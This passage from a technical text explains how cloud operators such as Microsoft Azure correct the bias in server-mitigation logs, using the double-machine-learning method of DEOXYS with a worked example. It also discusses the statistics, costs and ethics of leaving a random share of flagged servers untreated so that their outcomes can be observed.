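Operators also have logs of what they did to each server and what happened next. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses such logs at Microsoft to choose between rebooting an unresponsive server and moving its virtual machines elsewhere. Comparing the average downtime after each action would be misleading, because the older rules had chosen the action according to the server's condition.

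Deoxys uses a method called double machine learning to remove this bias:

1. One model predicts the downtime from the diagnostic signals.
2. Another predicts which action the old rules would take, given the same signals.
3. A third model relates the unexplained part of the downtime to the unexplained part of the action.

In a hypothetical group of similar servers, the old rules moved the virtual machines 70% of the time and rebooted the server the other 30%. Downtime was three minutes shorter than predicted after a move and seven minutes longer after a reboot. If a move is coded as 1 and a reboot as 0, subtracting the expected value of 0.7 leaves unexplained parts of 0.3 for a move and −0.7 for a reboot. Dividing each downtime difference by the matching unexplained part gives −3/0.3 = −10 and 7/(−0.7) = −10, so moving the virtual machines saves ten minutes of downtime compared with rebooting.

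Zhang and colleagues trained Deoxys on 20,218 events from one month. In a four-month randomised comparison in 2023, average downtime was 53% lower with Deoxys than with the old rules, based on 802 and 845 events. Deoxys fell back on the old rules when its estimate was too uncertain, which happened in about 2.3% of cases.

The method assumes that the logged signals include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the downtime. This is plausible for automatic rules, but less so if engineers also relied on what they saw or heard. The method also requires that both actions were taken on similar servers. If the old rules had always moved the virtual machines in the example, the unexplained part of the action would be zero, leaving nothing to compare.

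The method is hard to use for failure labels because a failure predictor usually triggers mitigation for every server whose score is above a threshold, which leaves no similar servers without mitigation for comparison. Deoxys does not have this problem because it acts on servers that have already stopped responding, so it does not have to estimate whether a server would have failed. Flagged servers that did not receive mitigation could help, such as those kept in use because the cluster had no spare capacity, but only if the reason for the exception was unrelated to their health.

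### Leaving some alerts without mitigation

An operator can estimate how many flagged servers would have failed by leaving a random share of them alone. If the operator does this with 10 of the 100 flagged servers in the example, about eight will fail and two will not. Each of the ten represents ten flagged servers, so giving them ten times the weight yields about 80 failures and 20 healthy servers. Adding the 80 missed failures brings the total to about 160. The model flagged half of these, which matches its true recall of 50%.

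*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* recommends a similar group for medical scores. The 2020 paper compares using this group to running a clinical trial, because random selection also shows whether the intervention works. In medicine, the patients in this group receive no score. Fleet operators can use a smaller group, because servers below the alert threshold receive no mitigation and so already show their true outcomes. Narya's do-nothing groups could supply labels unaffected by mitigation, although Azure created them to compare responses. Levy and colleagues found that a minimum share of 10% for each response worked best when Narya flagged fewer than 100 servers a day, and 5% when it flagged more.

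Ten untreated servers are too few for a reliable estimate, since a precision of 80% would have a margin of error of about 25 points. Leaving 100 of 1,000 flagged servers untreated would reduce the margin to about eight points, but about 80 of them would fail. At Azure's average of 5.6 virtual machines moved per flagged server, those failures would cause roughly 450 interruptions that mitigation could have prevented.

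The best size for the group depends on how many later predictions benefit from it. Suppose that each untreated alert costs *k*, and that *n* untreated alerts reduce the model's error so that each of *N* later alerts costs an extra *c*/*n*. The total cost is

*kn* + *cN*/*n*

This is lowest when *n* = √(*cN*/*k*). An operator with four times as many alerts therefore needs only twice as many untreated servers, which halves their share of the total. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues analyse a population whose risks keep changing and prove that the total cost can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3). At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large multiplies the cost by about 100, compared with 1,000 for a model with a lasting bias.

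They therefore argue that leaving no one untreated can be the less ethical choice, because an inaccurate score harms everyone who depends on it. However, their untreated patients still receive the standard care that doctors would give without a score. A cloud customer on a suspect server may have no such protection and probably does not know about the experiment.

Leaving servers alone is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether mitigation helps, as with Azure's warning about slow disk access. It is hardest to justify when the warning is reliable and the virtual machines are easy to move, because the operator then knowingly exposes some customers to an avoidable interruption. Better labels do not justify risking the only copy of a customer's data.

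Operators can reduce the harm by choosing servers that run internal test loads or recently checkpointed jobs, and by stepping in at the next sign of trouble. Each precaution makes the labels less representative. A test load may not trigger the faults that customers' programs do, and when staff step in early, the server becomes another uncertain positive.
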